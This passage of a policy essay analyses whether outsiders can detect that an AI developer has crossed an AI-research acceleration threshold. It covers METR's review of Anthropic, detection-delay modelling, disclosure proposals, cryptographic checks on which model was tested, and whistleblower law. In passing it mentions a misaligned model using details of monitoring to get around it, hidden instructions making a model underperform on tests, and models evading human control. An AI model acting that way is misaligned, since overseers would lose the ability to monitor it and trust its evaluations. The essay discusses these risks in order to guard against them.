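In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic added that an overall acceleration above two seemed plausible, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

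### How far below two is 1.97?

To see why, suppose that 1.97 is an unbiased estimate with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 0.3, and that nothing else is known about the true value. The standard error is illustrative, though METR later reported similar precision for its own estimate. The threshold of 2 is then (2 − 1.97) / 0.3 = 0.1 standard errors above the estimate, so the true value has about a 46% chance of exceeding it.

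More precise data would hardly help, since the estimate is so close to the threshold. With a standard error of 0.1, the chance would still be 38%. Bias matters much more. If the method tends to overstate acceleration by an amount *b*, the chance becomes 1 − Φ((0.03 + *b*) / 0.3), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Average error in the method | Estimate after correction | Chance that the true value exceeds 2 |
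|---|---|---|
| 0.3 too high | 1.67 | 14% |
| 0.1 too high | 1.87 | 33% |
| None | 1.97 | 46% |
| 0.1 too low | 2.07 | 59% |
| 0.3 too low | 2.27 | 82% |

Anthropic believed it had probably overestimated, which puts it in the upper part of the table. Without a figure for the likely error, nobody can say whether the chance that the threshold had been crossed was one in three or one in seven. In either case, "not yet by a factor of 2" fairly states the most likely answer, and "plausible" fairly describes the possibility that the threshold had been crossed.

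Anthropic's threshold doesn't specify how likely a crossing must be before it counts. The words "observe or expect" support Anthropic's reading, because people don't normally say they expect something that has a one-in-three chance of happening. But the threshold is meant to give early warning, and a company that waits until a crossing is more likely than not will often report it late. OpenAI took the more cautious approach when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. Under that standard, Anthropic would have had to report a crossing in August, given its private estimate.

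### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR's assessment ran from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working on it full-time and held around fifteen interviews with staff. METR also reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic shared analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work and forecasts for a future model. The records included the date each model became available to most employees, so METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

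METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models and had no access to them, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had measured. If Anthropic's tests had made every model look five points worse than it was, the estimate of acceleration wouldn't change, because both slopes would stay the same. The estimate would be distorted only if the tests had become better or worse at drawing out what models can do, or if the benchmarks had stopped registering improvements. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

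Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR staff, had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR found a doubling because it was looking for one. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

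### How solid is the doubling?

METR's main estimate is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The most important assumption is how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. The index has no natural unit, so the size of a point depends on how much harder one task is assumed to be than another. Recent progress appears faster if an analyst assumes wider gaps between the hardest tasks, and slower if the assumed gaps are narrower.

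When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores are too low, a later jump could look like a change of pace. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would make an ordinary recovery look like an acceleration.

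Data on unreleased models is the most important part of the public evidence. Mowshowitz thought that anyone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump with no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models made this argument untenable. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for its latest Haiku model. Outsiders could have seen the jump without Anthropic's cooperation, but they needed it to see what came afterward.

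The same graph can also be read more modestly. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew it with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, which also fit the data quite well. On this reading, Anthropic gained a lot at once and has since progressed faster than before, but not twice as fast. Anthropic's threshold concerns the rate of progress rather than a one-time gain, so which reading is right could determine whether the company has crossed it.

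The ratio also depends on the baseline. METR compared the present with an average over nineteen months, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the company's fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly. If that rate was 10% above METR's average, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.7. But engineers were already using AI during 2025, and if it was speeding them up then, the rate without AI was lower than METR's baseline and the true ratio is higher. No public data show which correction is larger.

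### How much of the speedup came from AI?

In the spring, Anthropic had attributed the acceleration to people. METR partly agreed, because it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. By October, it thought AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but stressed how uncertain this was. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

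If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would bring progress to about 1.7 times the old rate, short of a doubling. But the policy requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% easily qualifies. If METR is right about AI's share, any remaining doubt about the threshold concerns how much progress has sped up.

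Staff estimates of their own productivity had also changed since the spring. In informal Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji, the average answer was that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold. In the simple model above, a twelvefold gain in labour makes progress 2.2 times as fast, so the same reasoning that had placed Anthropic below the threshold now places it slightly above. METR, which in May had criticised a survey of 16 people for poor calibration, treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra found it surprising how closely the polls matched the roughly tenfold gain in labour she had calculated.

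The other way to cross the threshold, replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, seems further off. METR found that AI working alone couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

### The evidence that readers can't see

The public can examine only a benchmark trend, which is compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling. METR's conclusion also rests on material that Anthropic redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so readers cannot see the evidence for its stronger claims. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR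 wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This argument is strongest for algorithmic methods, which a rival could copy, and weaker for a bare estimate of how fast algorithms are improving, although a rival could still use that to infer which kinds of research are working.

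On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, writing that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the risk of helping competitors was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Anthropic's letter had not given the risk of a leak from the committee as its reason for refusing.

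### Was it underreporting?

On November 5, METR published its conclusions about the August report, along with its own assessment. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Cotra went further and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. The case for this is strong but incomplete. In the letter, White accepted that models were improving at around twice the earlier rate and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. These are close to the two conditions in Anthropic's policy, but White didn't mention the threshold. A month earlier, Anthropic had told investors in its stock-market prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which implies that it hadn't yet done so. The company can defend this position if its fastest earlier rate was well above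 METR's baseline, or if the change since October 2025 was partly a single jump. It hasn't published the figures that would settle either point.

None of this shows that Anthropic misjudged the evidence in August. METR's estimate drew on newer models and three more months of data. Anthropic's private estimate was just below two and came with a statement of which way it was likely to be wrong. An honest forecaster could have written the same. Anthropic also gave METR both versions of the report and let it publish the difference between them, which a company trying to hide that it had crossed the threshold would be unlikely to do. In the public report, Anthropic had acknowledged that it was less sure about Model 2 than about earlier models.

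The public wording is harder to defend. Readers who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" couldn't know that the estimate was almost exactly two, or that the company thought it might already be higher. The omitted sentence contained no method that a rival could copy, and Anthropic didn't use its right to redact when METR quoted the sentence in November. The omission also gave outsiders less time to prepare, because twelve weeks passed between Anthropic writing down that a crossing was plausible and the public learning of it. At twice the usual pace, AI research would make nearly six months of ordinary progress in that time.

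The case involves both honest uncertainty and underreporting. Anthropic was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold, and there is no good evidence that it believed they had and denied it. But it gave the public its best guess and kept most of its doubt private, even though an early warning should have conveyed that doubt. METR could establish that Anthropic had withheld it because METR had both versions of the report. Even after eleven weeks with Anthropic's records, however, METR couldn't determine whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

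## What can be inferred without the developer's cooperation?

Most outsiders have much less information than METR had at Anthropic. They can track how fast released models improve, test those models, and draw inferences from what companies and their staff make public. From this they can often show that a company probably has a stronger model than the one it sells, but they can rarely show that the model has crossed a particular threshold, because each of these signals also has an innocent explanation.

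### How far ahead are unreleased models?

Companies often use a model for weeks or months before they release it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23, 47 days before the model's release. METR had tested an early snapshot, so the true gap may have been longer. Outsiders can work out a minimum gap from such dates, but usually only after a model is released. Model 2 was an exception because Anthropic had chosen to describe it.

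A long gap before release doesn't mean a company is hiding anything. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, writes that a release involves building misuse filters and user interfaces, securing the model on partners' cloud services, and dealing with lawyers and communications staff. The company may also have to train the model in skills its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. Patel expects the gap to grow, partly because this work slows down research.

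An outsider can estimate what an internal model can do from its lead over public models and the public trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for METR that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours. A model *m* months ahead on this trend would have a horizon of 27 × 2^(*m*/3.6) hours. A six-month lead would multiply the horizon by 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, to about 86 hours, which is roughly two working weeks for a skilled person.

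| Lead over public models | Multiplier | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 47 days, as with the Mythos 5.2 snapshot | 1.35 | 36 hours |
| 3 months, the low end of Kokotajlo's 2025 guess | 1.78 | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.17 | 86 hours |
| 9 months, the high end of that guess | 5.66 | 153 hours |

The length of the lead matters most here, and outsiders know least about it. The doubling time seems more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A 10% change either way would put the six-month prediction between 77 and 97 hours.

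The horizons themselves are less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The prediction could then be anywhere from 37 to 197 hours. This error would affect public and internal models equally, so the internal model's horizon would still be 3.2 times that of the public one.

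Even that ratio is hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how difficult 228 tasks were for 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody outside the companies has measured a model with a horizon between 27 and 86 hours, so outsiders can't tell whether going from 27 to 86 hours is unusually hard or easy.

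### Why 86 hours doesn't prove a crossing

The trend comes from the best public models of several companies, and any one company may be ahead or behind. A company whose releases fall behind the trend may be keeping its best model for itself, or it may have had a disappointing training run. A lead measured in months can also be misleading. Anthropic's staff relied heavily on Model 2, but it was only about a month ahead on the company's index of general ability.

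Even if the prediction is right and a developer has a model with an 86-hour horizon, someone still has to argue that 86 hours crosses a threshold, because no developer discussed so far has defined its threshold as a time horizon. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unsupervised. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a computer can mark. The human times come from skilled people who were new to the problem, much like recent hires. An 86-hour horizon would therefore mean that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks of this kind that would take such a person about two working weeks.

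Real research is messier than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio of 33 also held at 50% success, a benchmark horizon of 86 hours would correspond to about 2.6 hours of OpenAI's own work. The ratios are rough because the internal figures depend on how each company defines a task and a success, but they are large enough that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as a measure of how much research a model can take over.

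Anthropic's threshold raises a further problem because it concerns the rate of progress and its cause, and a single horizon, however long, doesn't measure either.

A change in the doubling time would be more relevant. If the doubling time had fallen from 7.2 months to 3.6, progress measured in doublings would be twice as fast. But a trend that combines several companies' models can't show which company sped up. More computing power, better ideas from people, or training aimed at similar tasks could also have shortened the doubling time. METR needed Anthropic's internal records to separate these causes at the company, and even then it remained very uncertain.

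### Tests after release

Outsiders have the most control when they test a released model themselves, because they choose the tasks and how much effort to put into elicitation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks taken from the work of Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A company could cite this result as evidence that high benchmark scores don't mean a model can replace its researchers. But the result applies only to the released versions and to Epoch's kind of work.

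If a model shows more ability in tests after release than its developer reported, the developer may have underreported, or it may have tested honestly before someone outside built better tools, as Project Zero did with Naptime. An outsider could distinguish these by rerunning the test using only the tools that existed when the developer made its judgement. If the model still does much better than reported, the developer's testing was probably weak.

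METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that comes closer to measuring what Anthropic's threshold concerns. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model fine-tuning script. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which means they worked 1.8 times as fast.

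Random assignment improves on staff surveys because nobody has to guess how much a model helped. But the pilot used only one task, making code run faster, which suits AI well because the computer can measure every attempt. The pilot also compared two models with each other, so it didn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. Anthropic had already released Fable 5.2 by the time METR published the result.

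### Discoveries, leaks and computing power

Outsiders can sometimes learn about unreleased models from the work those models help produce. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) points to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician produced with an unreleased research version of Claude, and to the hundreds of mathematical results that an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate. A proof is unusually good evidence because mathematicians can check it without trusting the company. It gives a lower bound on what the model can do with the help it had.

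It is hard to infer a model's abilities from these discoveries because an expert may have steered the model, the company may have spent heavily on computing, or it may have published only the few successes from many attempts. A model can also be far better at mathematics than at running AI experiments, where results take longer to arrive and are harder to judge. The discoveries do show that the two companies had models well worth asking about. But both companies chose to publish the discoveries, and a company that wanted to conceal a milestone could have kept its results to itself.

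Mills also spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who described unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones. The most worried employees are probably the most likely to talk to a reporter, and the description could also fit unreleased models with an ordinary lead of a few months.

A company's computing capacity is harder to hide than a model. Outsiders can estimate it from data centres, electricity supply and chip purchases, then work out roughly how large a training run the company could carry out and how many copies of a model it could run. They can't tell from these estimates what the computers are doing. If a company doubles its capacity while the share that serves customers rises from a half to three quarters, the capacity left for its own research doesn't change. A sudden expansion may therefore reflect only higher demand for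 its products.

### What productivity figures can show

Companies publish figures on how much AI helps their staff. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that GPT-6 Astra had raised productivity so much before its general release that the team brought some plans forward by six months.

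These figures measure how much AI the company used, which may have little to do with how much it benefited. Agents can spend days on experiments that nobody needed, and staff use more of a tool when it becomes cheaper or when managers encourage them to. Sottiaux's six-month figure referred to product plans, so it would be a mistake to use it as the model's lead in the time horizon formula.

If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, OpenAI would have had 4.1 times its usual research labour. Under the simple model that Cotra used for Anthropic, overall progress would then be (1 + √4.1) / 2, or about 1.5, times as fast. In the same model, the 1.8-fold speedup in METR's pilot would raise the overall pace by only about a fifth, even if it held for all research. Outsiders should therefore be wary of treating a large productivity figure as an admission that progress has doubled. They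 also have reason to ask how much useful research the agents completed, since that figure is missing.

### How detection falls behind a crossing

Even a tester with good tools will usually be late to notice that an AI system has crossed a capability threshold. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) used a mathematical model to work out how late. The model places dangerous ability on a single scale. Testers can't observe a system's true level, *y*, so they estimate it as the highest level that any test has detected. The tests' sensitivity at each level, *r*, is high where testers have many good tests and low where they have few.

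If the threshold is at *y\** and the system's true level is *y*, the probability that testers have missed the crossing is exp(−∫*r*(*u*)d*u*), where *r*(*u*) is the sensitivity of testing at level *u* and the integral runs from *y\** to *y*. Only tests between these two levels can reveal the crossing. Just after a crossing the two levels are very close, so even sensitive tests will probably miss it. If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the probability of a miss is exp(−*k*(*y* − *y\**)), which shrinks as the system moves further past the threshold.

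Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5 and a system that gains one point per time step. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. They also consider testers who run out of good tests at level 6, where the sensitivity falls to 0.1.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Still missed after one step | Never detected | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|---|
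| 2 throughout | 14% | Almost 0% | 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 throughout | 61% | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| 2, then 0.1 above level 6 | 14% | 9% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| 0.5, then 0.1 above level 6 | 61% | 41% | 1.27 steps |

The testers in the bottom row have a shorter average delay than the 1.5 steps of testers who kept the same sensitivity throughout, even though they miss the crossing five times as often. The average includes only detected crossings, and when the tests run out, those are mostly the early ones. Anyone who judged the reporting system by its known cases would likewise overestimate how quickly it works.

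Outsiders also have to wait for a release, which adds to this delay. Suppose that one step in the model is one doubling of the time horizon, or 3.6 months, and that outsiders can start testing each AI model only six months after the company has it. With a sensitivity of 0.5, they would detect the crossing on average 11.4 months after it happened (6 + 1.5 × 3.6). Quadrupling the sensitivity would cut this to 7.8 months. Immediate access with the original tests would cut it to 5.4 months, so in this example earlier access helps more than better tests.

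The numbers are only illustrations, because nobody knows how sensitive real tests are, and Bova and colleagues assume that tests never raise false alarms. Real tests do, so developers have a credible reason to doubt an alarming result. Bova and colleagues warn that staff on a tight deadline may dismiss early warnings as false positives and put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal, which they list among the barriers to good testing. The company would then fail to report a crossing that its tests had detected on time.

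### Which disclosures would help?

Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if outsiders knew which internal models existed, when staff started using them and how well they performed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular reports on any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the model too. Developers would report whenever their use of such models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. At the November rate, a time horizon grows about 1.8-fold in 90 days, so even a report filed on time could soon be out of date.

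The reports would cover capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. Developers would give their internal models' scores on a few public tests of AI research skill and explain where those models had outperformed publicly released ones. They would state how long the internal models worked without human direction, from seconds to days. They would also disclose what share of the computing power for running models internally went to these models. This would address the main weakness of capacity estimates, which show how many computers a company has but not how it uses them.

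Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies may not accept their whole list, so they name four items to start with. Two concern safeguards and the response to worrying behaviour. The others are how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models and how much of the training process a human expert reviews. This is a poor selection for detecting an unreported crossing because it leaves out test scores and computing shares. They also decided not to ask, anywhere in the list, how long each model had been in use. A start date is easy to provide and reveals very little about methods, and without one outsiders can't tell whether a developer discovered a crossing late or just disclosed it late.

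METR published its own list in June 2025, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR asks developers to share more about how they train models and what their internal models can do, including models they never release. Developers could limit some of this information to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

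The AI Futures Project goes much further, proposing what it calls total research transparency. Nearly all AI research, including code, algorithms and experiments, would become public as it happened. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and some training data would stay secret. Anyone could buy computing time inside the research data centres and run experiments on unfinished models. The proposal is part of a plan in which the United States and China jointly limit how fast AI develops.

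| Proposal | Who would see the details | What it would add to outside inference | What could still hide a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | Regulators and trusted evaluators, with a public summary | Regular evidence on how far internal models are ahead | The developer writes the report |
| METR's list | Different groups, depending on sensitivity | Evidence on training and on models that never come out | Developers may avoid looking for risks |
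| Total research transparency | Everyone | Outsiders could run the tests themselves | Research outside the monitored data centres |

Patel suggests letting the public test the models instead. A developer could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. This would nearly remove the gap for the models that matter most to an AI research threshold. Critics may object that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a company that can't control a model well enough to release it shouldn't trust it to build the next one. This argument is persuasive for models that might pursue goals of their own, but weaker for misuse, since a model that could help make a weapon is safer with a few thousand vetted employees than with millions of unvetted users.

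### Security, trade secrets and rivals

METR conceded in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that transparency about internal models sometimes reduces security. An attacker, or a misaligned model, could use a detailed description of a company's monitoring to get around it. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give such details only to trusted outsiders, through the secure channels that auditors already use. Disclosing a test score or a date is much less risky, because thieves might learn from it that a model is worth stealing but not how to steal it.

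Trade secrets need more care because even summaries can reveal them. Disclosing that a new model belongs to a new family, for example, tells rivals that the company has finished a large training run. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and the public after a short delay, and replacing exact computing figures with relative ones. For instance, a company could disclose that the share of its computing going to internal models had risen by half without disclosing its total computing.

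*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes a more elaborate way to protect secrets. AI evaluators would have read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes, inside a secure environment with no outside connection. They would release only the probabilities of specified dangerous events, plus sealed explanations for the regulator. Abaluck first wants proof that the evaluators can forecast well, for example by predicting how unreleased models will score on future benchmarks. Their forecasts would still depend on the company supplying complete records, so the plan includes regular audits of what they receive.

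Disclosure might help rivals copy a method, or show them that a company had moved a lot of computing power into automated research and prompt them to rush to do the same. Confidential reports to a regulator address both concerns, but the public has to trust the regulator. Total research transparency would allow the copying. The AI Futures Project guesses that about two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects, but argues that companies would have less reason to race for secrets they couldn't keep, and that the agreement between the two governments would limit the pace. Without such an agreement, a single country or company that published everything would mostly help its competitors.

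Disclosure duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems, as METR acknowledges in its list. A fixed schedule of required tests helps because the company can't avoid a bad result by not testing, but it doesn't fix tests that are too weak.

The most serious limitation is that outsiders can't easily verify a developer's reports. Charnock and colleagues admit that a developer could understate what its internal models can do, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because a false statement stays on record and may be exposed later. The risk of exposure should deter deliberate lies if someone is likely to find the contrary evidence, but it won't deter a company that has deceived itself about what its models can do.

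### Could cryptography show which model was tested?

Outsiders might be able to verify which model is answering their questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's assurance checklist for GPT-5 increased METR's confidence in the results. Cryptography could replace part of the trust that METR placed in that checklist.

The developer would first compute a hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, and the developer can publish it without revealing the weights. Each time the model answered a question, the developer would produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the answer came from running the hashed weights on that question, also without revealing them. The evaluator would check the proof against the hash, and the check would fail if the developer had substituted a weaker model.

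Producing such a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, so it is impractical to prove every step of a task that takes an agent days. Evaluators could instead ask for proofs of a random sample, if the developer must submit all the answers before learning which ones they will check. If a weaker model had given 10% of the answers, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). Having a secure chip sign a statement of which weights it loaded takes less computing, but evaluators then have to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

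The fingerprint would also have to cover the instructions, tools and settings around the model. Otherwise a developer could run the right weights with a hidden instruction to underperform. Any further training changes the fingerprint, so a mismatch between the snapshot METR tested and the released Mythos 5.2 would show that the two differ, but not whether one is more capable.

Cryptography could confirm that evaluators had tested the model the developer said they were testing, but not that it was the developer's best model, because a developer can choose not to compute a fingerprint for a model it wants to hide. To find a hidden model, evaluators would need a full account of the company's large training runs, or an insider who knows the model exists.

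## Can employees reveal what evaluations miss?

Insiders can reveal that a hidden model exists. They also know what happened between a test and the published report, which an outside evaluator has to reconstruct from whatever records the company provides.

Employees can know about results a company left out. The Anthropic staff who worked on the August risk report knew twelve weeks before the public that the company considered a doubling of AI progress plausible. Staff can also tell whether an unpublished test was ever run, which outsiders couldn't do when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. Engineers know which model they use for difficult work, so they may notice if the company gives evaluators a weaker one.

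Employees may be most useful when a company reinterprets a threshold, because no test of the model can show whether the interpretation is new. Someone who attended the relevant meetings at OpenAI would know whether it had always meant its misalignment safeguards to apply only to models with long-range autonomy, or adopted that interpretation once it had a model to release.

Staff can't reveal what nobody in the company knows, and weak tests can leave everyone unaware that a model has crossed a capability threshold. However, an engineer may have seen the model do in daily work what it failed to do in the test.

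### Whom California protects

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars AI developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or using contracts or company policy to prevent them. A covered employee is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

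A person who tests models for help with biological weapons clearly fits this definition, but an engineer who trains models may not, even though that engineer could be among the first to see a startling score. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law also leaves out contractors, consultants and external auditors. On that reading, the law doesn't protect the METR employees who now work in Anthropic's offices. Some contractors may still have a claim. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* warns developers that California defines "employee" broadly and can hold joint employers liable.

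Employees outside the definition can still rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which SB 53 leaves intact. It protects people who reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation of the law, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list. Luskin thinks it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

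SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee on the investigation every month, and show reports and responses every quarter to its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. Directors who received a report about a hidden milestone would find it hard to say later that they hadn't known. OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" in June 2024, which it mentioned in reply to an open letter from current and former employees, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A California Assembly analysis cites the complaint in that letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about AI's risks.

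If the company retaliates, the employee can sue but must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. A judge can order temporary relief and award legal fees. Greenberg Traurig reads the law as also allowing damages, but Luskin points out that the text doesn't spell out damages or back pay, so an employee who loses a large salary may not be able to recover it.

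The public will see very little of what employees report. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual summary for the legislature and the governor. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A reader of the summary might learn that employees had complained about misreported capabilities, but probably not which company or model they meant.

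### Would a milestone count if nobody could show danger?

SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that the developer has violated SB 53 itself. The danger is hard to show because a catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Luskin considers that standard too high. But an employee who reports a violation doesn't have to meet it, and needs only a reasonable belief that the violation occurred, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

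SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and bars them from making misleading statements about doing so. Many unreported crossings, though not all, would therefore involve a violation.

| What the employee knows | Would a report qualify without proof of danger? |
|---|---|
| The framework promised a test and nobody ran it | Yes, as a failure to follow the framework |
| Managers concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, and the system card denies it | Very likely, as a misleading statement |
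| A model used only inside the company has crossed, and the public doesn't know | Only if the framework promised disclosure, or the company withheld a required summary from the state |
| The tests were weak, but managers believed the results | Probably not, unless the framework promised stronger tests |
| Managers chose a favourable reading of a vague threshold | Doubtful, if the reading was reasonable and in good faith |

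Public oversight of internal models is weak because SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others. For models used internally, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, normally every three months, but has nothing to summarise if it made no assessment.

SB 53 also may not cover thresholds for AI research. It lists three ways a model can cause a catastrophe: helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading human control. Faster AI research isn't on the list, so a company could argue that its research threshold isn't part of the framework the law enforces. An employee could answer that the threshold exists to give early warning that a model might evade human control. The text doesn't settle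 the question, and few employees would want to risk their careers to test it.

### Federal and European rules

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley proposed in May 2025, would remove several of these obstacles. According to Luskin, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors across the industry, require only that they act in good faith, and void agreements that force disputes into private arbitration. It would still cover only disclosures about a possible violation or a security vulnerability, and breaking a purely voluntary promise to report a milestone might be neither. The bill was still a proposal when Luskin wrote in October 2025. A year later, ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) described Congress as inactive on regulating AI.

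The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group, covering contractors as well as employees, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. The AI Act extends the directive to people who report violations of the Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, also runs a channel for anonymous reports. As in California, an employee who discloses an unreported milestone is protected only if the company may have broken a legal duty.

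### How likely is it that someone reports?

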